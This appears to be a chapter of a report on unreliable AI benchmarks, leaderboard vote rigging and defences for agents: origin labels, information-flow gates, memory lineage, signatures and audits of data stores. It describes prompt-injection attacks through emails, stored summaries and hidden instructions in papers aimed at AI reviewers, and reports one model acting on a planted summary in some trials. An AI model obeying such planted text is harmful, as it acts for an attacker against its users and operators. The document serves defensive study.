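"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for quick sketches. It reports 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet's set of 50,000 test photographs, about 6%. Experts who also checked photographs that hadn't been flagged as possible errors put the figure nearer 20%, but more than half of the errors they found among those photographs were pictures that fitted two labels.

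Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models. But on the mislabelled photographs alone, the order almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th when scored against the corrected labels, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large models seemed to have learned the annotators' habitual mistakes. The method may exaggerate the reversal, because the researchers used another ResNet model to find the errors and suggest the corrected labels.

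### How wrong answers can reverse a ranking

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of faulty marking on a score. If θ is the share of questions a model really answers correctly, its measured score is

r = sθ + α(1 − θ),

where s is the chance that the test accepts a correct answer and α is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If s and α are the same for models A and B, then

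r_A − r_B = (s − α)(θ_A − θ_B).

Marking errors that don't favour either model shrink the gap between their scores but can't change their order, as long as the test accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Suppose the router company tests two models on 1,000 questions from closed tickets, using the support agents' replies as reference answers. In 60 of those replies, the agent wrongly told the customer to switch off the firewall. Model B often repeats this advice because it was trained on older tickets that contain it.

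| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 940 questions with sound references | 780 | 765 |
| Correct answers to the other 60, which the test rejects | 45 | 25 |
| Answers that repeat the wrong reference, which the test accepts | 5 | 30 |
| True score | 82.5% | 79.0% |
| Measured score | 78.5% | 79.5% |

Model A is better by 3.5 percentage points but comes second by one. On the questions with sound references it leads by 1.6 points, and on the others B's measured lead is 41.7 points. If these gaps stayed the same, the order would reverse once the share of wrong references, e, satisfied

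e > 1.6 / (1.6 + 41.7) ≈ 3.7%.

That is only slightly above the average error rate Northcutt and colleagues found. The company would be more likely to choose B, the model that gives its customers the bad advice.

### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's organisers attracted contributors with $500,000 in prizes and the offer of co-authorship. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature, explains that contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. A question generally went forward only if the models failed it.

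This filter keeps difficult questions, but also questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers those correctly appears to fail. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions for human review. Suppose every attempt was a separate question and 4% had a wrong reference answer. If the models failed all of those, the share of wrong answers among the questions sent for review would be

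0.04 × 70,000 / 13,000 ≈ 22%.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine and select the questions. Because the subjects were so specialised, the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. The model that marks the answers doesn't catch errors in the solutions either, because it is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

Later checks produced very different error rates:

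| Who checked | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers | Two samples of 200 questions, which students solved in full | Estimated expert disagreement of 15.4% after corrections |
| FutureHouse, a developer of AI research agents | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | About 29% conflicted with published research |
| The organisers | A biology, chemistry and health subset, with several reviewers per question | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough |
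| Researchers at Alibaba | All 2,500 questions | 668 sound as released, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. The benchmark's organisers replied that a single reviewer can miss an old paper that supports an answer, and that some questions rely on contributors' unpublished laboratory experience. This may be true, but outsiders can't check answers that rely on unpublished experience, so they have to trust the contributors.

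The Alibaba figures come from Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*. They don't mean that only 668 questions had correct answers, because some of the revised questions had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues also tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised version | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised version |
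|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The changed questions are those with new text or a new reference answer. GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 on these questions, which suggests they made up roughly a quarter of the text-only set. The overall order of the models stayed the same, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the changed questions.

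Zhai and colleagues used leading models to identify suspicious questions and propose repairs, so some of the improvement may come from revisions that favour the answers such models give. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, one of which was in the test, but it gained no more than most of the other models.

Developers can now use the original HLE, Alibaba's revised version or a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that FutureHouse vetted. The organisers have also promised HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version. A reported score therefore means little unless the version is stated. The original has an error rate of around 15%, so small differences between high scores on it are weak evidence of which model is better.

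### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the benchmark as a "human-validated subset" of SWE-bench. OpenAI had hired software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each, and kept 500. Because OpenAI's endorsement was based on this review, developers had better reason to trust the tasks than if OpenAI had merely hosted them. Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were still invalid.

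OpenAI then examined the benchmark again. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks that models often failed. But even if none of the other tasks had serious faults, 82 of 500 is 16.4%, well above Epoch's estimate.

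The projects' tests were sound checks of the original programmer's work, but nobody had written them to judge other solutions, and most faults came from using them that way. In one task, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix would fail if the model had chosen another name. In another, the programmer had fixed three problems at once and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

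OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training, since the projects are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled an option from the software's later release notes. The tests required that option, but the task didn't specify it. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions.

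OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. By November, Epoch had labelled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page. Some researchers still use it, for example in the Kerkoporta backdoor experiments. Comparing one model before and after a change is safer than comparing models from different developers, which may have seen different benchmark answers in training.

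### A recommendation made before the audit

The Center for AI Safety also adopted the new benchmark. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the center's public dashboard would track SWE-Bench Pro to give a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. A visitor might reasonably have taken the benchmark's presence on the dashboard, or OpenAI's recommendation of it, as evidence that the tasks were sound.

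OpenAI had checked SWE-Bench Pro for signs that models knew the answers, and found fewer than before, but it audited the quality of the tasks only after recommending them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit's results for the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. Five human engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

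The true number could be higher, because the engineers didn't review tasks that the filter had passed. Some faults raise scores instead of lowering them. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common label was that an incomplete solution could pass the tests. This helps explain how the best model passed 80.3% of tasks even though about 30% were broken.

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the coding benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI has an interest in which coding tests people use, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the company announced the audit alongside a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI was also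 correcting its own advice, and anyone can inspect the public tasks.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became the company LMArena. Its software gives each model a rating R that fits the votes as well as possible. The predicted chance that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A ten-point lead gives model A a 51.4% chance of winning each comparison, or about 514 wins in 1,000. If 14 of those votes went to model B instead, the two would be tied. Leading models often have similar ratings, so a few votes can change their order.

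*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, January 2025) showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time, and then vote for or against it. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to alter the leaderboard.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues pointed out that any given model would appear in only about 1% of new comparisons, because the site had more than 190 models. But the site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also move that model up or down. They used these votes too, and improved a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes added to a record of about 1.7 million.

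Careless voters can also distort the ranking. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) found that if 10% of votes were careless or malicious, a model could move up to five places.

Chatbot Arena's developers worked with Huang and colleagues on countermeasures. The site already had bot protection, vote rate limits and software to detect malicious users. Its developers were adding logins and a further test to tell people from bots. The estimate of a thousand votes is for a site without these defences, so manipulating the live site would probably be much harder. Both rigging studies used simulations or past votes, and neither shows that anyone has rigged the public ranking.

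### When an interested company controls the test

The concern in two disputes in 2025 was that a company's control over a test could make its scores misleading even if the questions and votes were sound, which is the reverse of the ownership error.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch couldn't share the questions and answers with other companies without OpenAI's written permission. Many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known that an AI company was paying for the work, and Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

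OpenAI's access to the solutions doesn't show that it trained on them. The 50 reserved problems offer a partial check, because a model that had learned the other solutions should do worse on the reserved ones. But for a model with a true score of 30%, the standard error on 50 problems is about 6.5 percentage points, so the check would only reveal a large difference.

Keeping the problems private made it harder for models to learn the answers, but it also made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. A reader noticed a nonsensical formula in one of the few public examples, and Epoch corrected it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a much larger revision on 12 June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the originals, and a different arrangement with OpenAI wouldn't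 have prevented these errors. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's blog, Epoch found that the revision raised all models' scores but left their ranking similar.

The other dispute concerned private testing on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many unreleased models there and disclose only the results they liked. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4.

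Publishing only the best of many results inflates a score even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of five points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about ten points above the true rating. New votes after release would remove this advantage, but the developer would still have learned what Arena's visitors like.

LMArena disputed parts of the study. It said that it had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024, that one developer's choice to submit more models didn't make the process unfair to others, and that there was no sense in publishing scores for models nobody could use. But LMArena had already criticised Meta over a related problem. In April 2025, Meta had ranked near the top with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which differed from the model it released.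 LMArena changed its own policies and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

### Model judges that read the text of the party being judged

When a language model marks answers or reviews papers, it reads text written by someone with an interest in the result. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers on a public preprint site contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most were about computer science. Nature separately found 18 such papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries.

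Some authors or their institutions withdrew papers, and at least one university promised guidelines on the use of AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning called such hidden instructions scientific misconduct. Some authors defended them as a way to catch reviewers who broke a conference's rules by using AI. That defence is weak for instructions that asked only for praise, because any reviewer they caught would also have given the author a better review. The reports counted papers with hidden instructions, so they don't show how often the instructions changed a review.

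Authors have authority over what their paper claims but not over the verdict it receives, just as a customer can describe a complaint in a ticket but can't set the refund policy.

A paper can also influence a model without giving it any instructions. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of a paper that describes itself as widely regarded by experts as the best in its field. They call resistance to such influence judgment integrity, and define it as

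J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Here J is the model's verdict, q the user's request, d the paper, and δ added text that has no bearing on the paper's quality. Adding δ should not change the verdict.

Qu and colleagues argue that existing defences leave this problem largely unsolved. A filter that removes hidden instructions may miss ordinary self-praise. Restricting which tools an agent can use doesn't help, because the agent can write a biased review using only permitted tools. A developer can add irrelevant praise to answers that a model judge has already scored and check whether the scores change, but this tests only the kinds of praise the developer has thought of.

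## Recording origin with labels and signatures

A model that reviews a paper or answers a support ticket usually gets no reliable record of who wrote the text it reads. Developers can supply one by attaching an origin label to each item when it arrives and having software carry the label through every later step, which works well for text that models keep rewriting. Signatures are better suited to finished files such as datasets and models. Developers can sign these files and admit only those whose signatures and accompanying statements pass a check.

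### Labels that follow the data

Most label-tracking systems use a version of Biba's minimum rule, so a result gets the lowest level among its inputs. Ordinary code, called a gate, then checks each action the model requests. If an action needs level 1 and the material it is based on has level 0, the gate blocks the action, whatever the model has concluded.

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes a gate called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). Its five levels, from lowest to highest, are tool descriptions, output from untrusted tools, output from trusted tools, the user's input, and the operator's instructions. ARM records every tool call and every returned item in a graph. When the model requests another call v, ARM traces the graph back to all the data that led to it and computes

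MinTrust(v) = min τ(u), taken over all data items u among the ancestors of v,

where τ(u) is the level that u received on arrival. By default, ARM blocks any call that falls below the level of a trusted tool's output.

ARM can label the fields of a record separately, for example marking a contact's name as trusted and an email address supplied by an outsider as untrusted. It also tracks refusals, because an agent that asks for a protected file and gets "permission denied" learns that the file exists, and a planted instruction could make the agent reveal this. ARM links each refusal to the next call and blocks that call, even if it is harmless.

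Chinaei compared ARM with a simpler method on three hand-built attacks. The simpler method checked only whether each value in a request had appeared earlier in the session. ARM blocked all three attacks and the simpler method blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. But each attack was designed so that blocking it required one of ARM's features, so the result shows only that those features work as intended. The test didn't measure how ARM compares with other complete systems or how much legitimate work it would block.

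ARM's graph covers one session, but many assistants save notes and read them weeks later. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, built a system that stores the label with the note. Each note carries its writer's signature, a trust level, and a list of its parents, meaning the items in the model's input when it wrote the note. The levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. A derived note c gets

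trust(c) = max trust(p), taken over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ.

Here w is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much p influenced c, and τ is now a threshold. The simplest version sets w to 1 for everything in the model's input, which gives the minimum rule again. Another version uses a second model to estimate the influence, so that a note doesn't lose trust because of a document the first model didn't use.

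These estimates can also remove a label that should have stayed. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting. By the fifth summary, it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, that summary counts as trusted, although its content originally came from a stranger.

The main test used a scripted agent instead of a live model, so every attack either always worked or never did:

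| How the planted text gets into memory | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider writes a note with an unregistered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent saves an outsider's text under its own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises an outsider's document and saves the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

With a live model, GPT-5.3 Codex, a planted summary triggered the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With GPT-5.2, it never triggered the action, with or without MemLineage. Saving a note took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved notes took about 0.7 milliseconds.

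### A model with an input for origin

ARM and MemLineage restrict what a model can do without changing the model. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) changes the model so that each token comes with a number for its source: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user's input and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted outside content.

Language models use a mechanism called attention, which scores how much each token i should draw on each earlier token j. The researchers added a term to that score:

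a(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(r_i, r_j).

The first part is standard and depends on what the tokens contain, while the second depends only on their source numbers, r_i and r_j. Training starts with B strongly negative wherever the model's output or the user's input would draw on untrusted content. The application assigns the source numbers, so an attacker can't change them by rewording a planted instruction.

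The researchers compared each origin-aware model with the original model and with a version fine-tuned on the same attack examples but without the origin input. The table shows attack success on PI-Attack, a dataset not used in training. The win rate, adjusted for length, is the share of ordinary requests for which a judge model preferred the new model's answer to the original's. A win rate of 50% means no change in quality.

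| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, fine-tuned only | Attack success, origin-aware | Win rate, fine-tuned only | Win rate, origin-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 33.8% | 13.9% | 0.05% | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 58.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 34.8% | 3.7% | 0% | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% | 28.0% | 42.7% |

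None of the existing defences that Zhang and colleagues tried on Llama stopped every attack on all three unfamiliar datasets. The origin-aware model stopped nearly every one. GCG, an attack that uses full knowledge of the model to search for an effective string of text, succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original model and 1.4% of the time against the origin-aware version.

The win rates understate how much usefulness the model loses, because they come from open-ended user requests. The model suppresses everything labelled 3, including the useful parts of a retrieved document. The researchers avoided this problem in the training data's attack examples by labelling only the planted sentence as untrusted and the text around it as permitted. They could do this because they had planted the sentence themselves. A company that receives a customer's email about a fault doesn't know which sentence,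 if any, is an attack. If the company labels the whole email 3, the model may be unable to use the customer's description of the fault.

### One email and a blocked order

Suppose a customer writes to the router company, "My router drops the connection every hour, so please send a replacement. I've moved to 14 Mill Lane." The company uses the three-level scale from the refund example, and its gate requires level 1 for any order.

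| Step | Sources and their levels | Level of the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail server stores the email | Customer 0 | 0 | Stored with its label |
| An assistant writes a case note | Email 0, assistant 1 | 0 | Saved with its label |
| Next day, another assistant drafts a reply | Case note 0, warranty rules 2, assistant 1 | 0 | An employee can read the draft |
| It tries to order a router for 14 Mill Lane | Everything above | 0 | The gate blocks the order |

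The label is still attached after a rewrite and a night in storage, whereas the wiki page's label was lost. The block is also reasonable, since anyone could write such an email to get a free router. But genuine customers write the same email, and the company wants to send them routers.

The problem then spreads, because the case note stays in the assistant's input. If an employee asks the assistant to order printer paper later in that session, the gate blocks that too. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state as a label explosion, in which every item carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

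Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured label creep in a simulator without language models. Their labels marked sensitive data rather than untrusted data, but spread in the same way. They gave five agents tasks of 20 tool calls and marked some calls as sensitive. When four calls were sensitive, routing all messages through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points over the best layout for the task. Direct links between agents and dividing the work among more agents both reduced label creep, but the number of links to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No layout prevented label creep entirely, so the researchers concluded that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

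Finer labels allow some legitimate actions that coarser labels block. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions, such as payments and emails, in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. A gate that judged the whole input allowed none of them, while one that checked the source of each value, such as the payee and the amount, completed nine, sometimes by replacing an attacker's value with one from a trusted source.

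Another approach keeps the email away from the model that makes decisions. A planning model controls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address as a sealed variable that the planner can pass on without reading. This works when the plan doesn't depend on the email, but here the plan depends on whether the customer wants a replacement, a refund or just an apology.

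In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that strict label policies reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks with planted attacks. They consider the comparison somewhat unfair because the figure for unprotected agents assumes that a person approves every action that needs approval.

### Endorsing the email or the address

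Someone or something must raise the level of the customer's request before the order can go through. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, can ask its user to endorse a whole item instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user endorses the email once and the agent carries out all ten. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions on AgentDojo than FIDES, an earlier label-tracking system.

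A user who endorses the email also endorses any hidden instruction in it, so they have to read it properly. Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions in sessions without attacks and assumed the user would approve, so their results don't show how often people would endorse a malicious email. People who get many such requests tend to approve them without reading them, a problem known as confirmation fatigue.

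Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, automate part of the job for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They require that the value being checked not influence the check. One part of the system, which never sees the value, uses trusted sources to work out what would be acceptable, and ordinary code then tests whether the value matches. For example, if a forum post recommends a software package called termcolor, the system doesn't ask a model whether termcolor is suitable, because an attacker could choose a name worded to persuade the model. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value they chose through it.

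With one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the system completed 86.2% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 18.5% for an earlier design that kept the planner from seeing the screen. No attack succeeded against the system.

The router company could do the same with the delivery address. A program that hasn't read the email compares the address in it with those on the customer's account. Because 14 Mill Lane isn't among them, the program asks the customer to log in and add it. The login supplies the authority that the email lacked, because customers can decide where their own parcels go. It doesn't show that the router is faulty, so the company would have to check that separately or accept the business risk that it isn't.

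An email might also contain an instruction for the assistant to mark the email as verified. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of label tracking, a value stays untrusted after the endorsement step if untrusted text led the program to that step.

A model can still be persuaded even when labels and endorsements are correct. Qu and colleagues judge that CaMeL, a system that separates planning from untrusted text, fully protects instructions and data flow but does not protect the model's judgement. A customer who convincingly describes an undamaged router as damaged may still get a replacement.

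### Who assigns the first label

Everything above depends on the 0 in the first row of the email table. If the developer who connects the ticket archive to ARM had to choose between "trusted tool" and "untrusted tool", they would probably pick "trusted tool", because the company runs the archive, requires a login and keeps backups. Every ticket would then enter at or above ARM's default threshold, and the gate would let a stranger's instruction through even though the graph is complete and the minimum is correct. The mistake of treating ownership as trustworthiness would now be in a configuration file, which applies it to every ticket automatically.

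Chinaei acknowledges that the method is only as good as the labels on tool outputs. Labeling fields separately doesn't help if a developer lets every field inherit the level of the whole record.

Seip and colleagues offer a better test for choosing a label. They treat a part of the screen as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. For the ticket archive, the developer would ask who can change what a field shows, regardless of who runs the database. The ticket's body and the customer's name both fail this test. Strictly speaking, the arrival time fails too, because the customer chooses when to write, but a time can hardly contain an instruction.

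MemLineage's results on AgentDojo depend partly on a correct first label. The researchers used six pairs of banking tasks and attacks, with an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attacker's transfer went through in all six without a defence and in none with MemLineage. When the gate could also replace the attacker's payee with the one on a trusted bill, the agent completed four of the six original tasks, up from two. The researchers took that bill from the benchmark's answer key. They suggest that a real system could use invoices from a bank's own interface, but whoever sent the invoice would still have written the payee's name, so the interface alone would not justify labelling the invoice as trusted.

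### What a signature proves

To sign a file, software computes the file's cryptographic hash and processes it with a private key that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a widely used system that ties signatures to a person's or program's login and records them in a public log.

An attestation is a signed statement about a file. Under the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework, attestations record which service built a piece of software, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the components, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing AI models that covers the hash of each file in a model's directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start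 Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signature at download is still a manual step.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose making the check compulsory. Before a model or dataset enters a company's training or production systems, a gate would verify its signature and the attestations about its data, code and build environment. The gate would also scan for harmful code, then admit, block or quarantine the file. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but has no results yet.

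A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed these exact bytes. Signatures would help prevent strangers from exploiting abandoned Hugging Face names. If DentalAI had signed its model and users' software had accepted only models signed with DentalAI's key, a stranger who took over the name could not have passed off another model as the original. But a signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings files, which publishers often leave out when they sign a model's parameters.

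The signature does not prove that the signer wrote the content, read it or checked it. The router company could sign its collection of agent recordings, and the signature would be valid even if the recordings contained a stranger's instructions. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors either.

Ouyang and Hou make the same point about tools. A signature can show that a result came from a particular tool, but an attacker may still have influenced the result if the tool reads text that the attacker controls. Their signatures-only test accepted the poisoned summary because the agent really had written and signed it. If the summariser that updated the company's wiki had signed its page, the line about refunds would still have been wrong.

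Attestations can add the missing facts if somebody records them. A buyer learns more from a signed statement that a dataset contains 4,000 sessions from named websites than from just a signature on the file. The statement is still the signer's claim, and a careless signer can leave out a website.

### Old data and the cost of labelling

Companies may object that labels are too expensive and that their existing data has none. The expense comes from deciding on labels for every tool and field and handling the legitimate work that the gate blocks. ARM and MemLineage both add little computation.

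A company can reduce the effort of labelling by assigning labels to write paths instead of individual items. One rule can give level 0 to every record that came through the ticket form, including records from ten years ago, if the database still shows which records came through it. Seip and colleagues similarly save effort by writing one set of rules for each type of page on a website.

This doesn't work for the wiki page or the merged help article, where nobody recorded who wrote which line. By default, MemLineage trusts a derived note that has no recorded parents. That keeps old notes useful, but it also lets through any text whose origin has been lost. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on such notes. By the researchers' analysis, it would also block one of their four harmless test tasks, in which the agent follows a user's own saved reminder to send an email.

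*APPA* (2026) lets tools without labels keep running and lets software assign labels later, but only up to a ceiling fixed in advance. Its guarantee assumes that each late label is at least as strict as the one a complete labelling would have given. For a ten-year-old wiki page, only the lowest label is certain to meet this condition.

The company could therefore start all such pages at level 0 and endorse the ones it needs. Employees could still read the rest, and the assistant could still quote it in answers that trigger no action. If search logs show that a few hundred pages supply most of the assistant's answers, the departments responsible for those pages could check them first. The finance department would then see the line about refunds above 500 euros.

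Signing the old archive is quicker but proves much less. The signature shows that nobody has altered the archive since it was signed, but it also protects any text planted before then.

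## Auditing data that an organisation already controls

A company with an old, unlabelled archive can find out how much of it outsiders wrote only by auditing it. An ordinary security audit checks who can log in, whether the backups work and whether anyone has made unauthorised changes. The email in the EchoLeak attack would have passed all of these checks. An audit of authorship needs different steps:

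1. List every write path into the store.
2. For each path, identify the least trusted party who can use it, directly or through a program.
3. Draw a random sample of items and trace each one to its author.
4. Compare the stored copies with their sources.
5. Check that deleting an item at its source also removes the copies.
6. Record who accepted which items, for what use and after what check.

### An audit of the company wiki

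Suppose the router company audits its wiki. The permission settings list three kinds of editor: employees, the overnight summariser and a program that imports help articles. For each program, the auditor has to find out what it reads and who can write to those sources, and continue until every path ends at a person. An auditor who checked only the permission settings would give every path level 1.

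| Editor in the permission settings | What the editor draws on | Least trusted party | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Their own knowledge, and sometimes text pasted from emails | Employee, or the sender of a pasted email | 1, or 0 for pasted text |
| Summariser | Tickets and manuals | Anyone who finds the ticket form | 0 |
| Import program | Manuals and the public router forum | Anyone with a forum account | 0 |

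The auditor then samples 200 lines, because a single page can have several authors. Suppose 150 lines trace back to employees, 34 trace back to customers or forum users, and 16 can't be traced to anyone. The auditor estimates that outsiders wrote 17% of the wiki, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 22%, and that another 8% has no known author.

Comparing these lines with their sources shows that the refund and firewall sentences both lost qualifying words when they were added to the wiki, though nobody attacked it.

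To test deletion, the auditor can submit a harmless ticket about an invented product, wait until the summariser has run, and delete the ticket. A search for the product's name then shows which stores still have a copy, and may also reveal a write path missing from the list. Ask Astro would have failed this test. A search can't show whether a model has already trained on the ticket, so the auditor has to check the training records for that.

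Finally, the finance department checks the refund line against its own rules and either removes or endorses it. A useful record of an endorsement contains the exact text, the checker's name, the date, the evidence used and the approved purpose. If it also contains a hash of the text, software can cancel the endorsement when somebody edits the line. The company could store the record in an attestation. Without such a record, the next auditor has to repeat the work or assume that somebody must have checked the page because it has been on the wiki for years.

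### How many items an auditor has to read

If a share p of the items in a store is bad and the auditor draws n items at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single item is fine, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n are. For a 95% chance of drawing a bad item, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small. The formula treats each draw as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the store.

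| Bad share | An example from the experiments | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Poisoned recordings in the τ-Bench environment-poisoning test | 59 |
| 2.5% | 100 planted traces among 4,000 | 119 |
| 0.5% | Preference data that corrupted a reward model | 598 |
| 0.0025% | 250 items, enough to make models write gibberish, in a store of ten million | About 120,000 |

At one minute per item, 120,000 items take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

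The auditor must also recognise a bad item on reading it. If they recognise a share r of the bad items they see, the chance of finding one falls to

1 − (1 − pr)^n.

If r is 10%, the auditor needs 598 items instead of 59 at 5% poisoning, and about 1.2 million instead of 120,000 in the last row. A rate of 10% isn't especially pessimistic for subtle attacks, since the guardrail models caught fewer than 8% of the planted traces. A person might catch more, but those traces looked routine.

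It is easy to read too much into a sample with no bad items. If an auditor who would recognise any bad item reads 500 items and finds none, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.6% of the items in the store are bad. In a store of ten million, that could still mean up to 60,000 bad items, or 240 times the 250 in the table.

Random review is good at measuring common faults, such as lines without a known author, careless labels or wrong reference answers. Humanity's Last Exam estimated an error rate of about 15% from samples of only 200 questions. Random review can also work for a small fine-tuning dataset, where an attacker may have to plant a few per cent of the examples and a reviewer can read a hundred in a day. But it is nearly useless for finding a few hundred planted items among millions.

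### Reviewing by source

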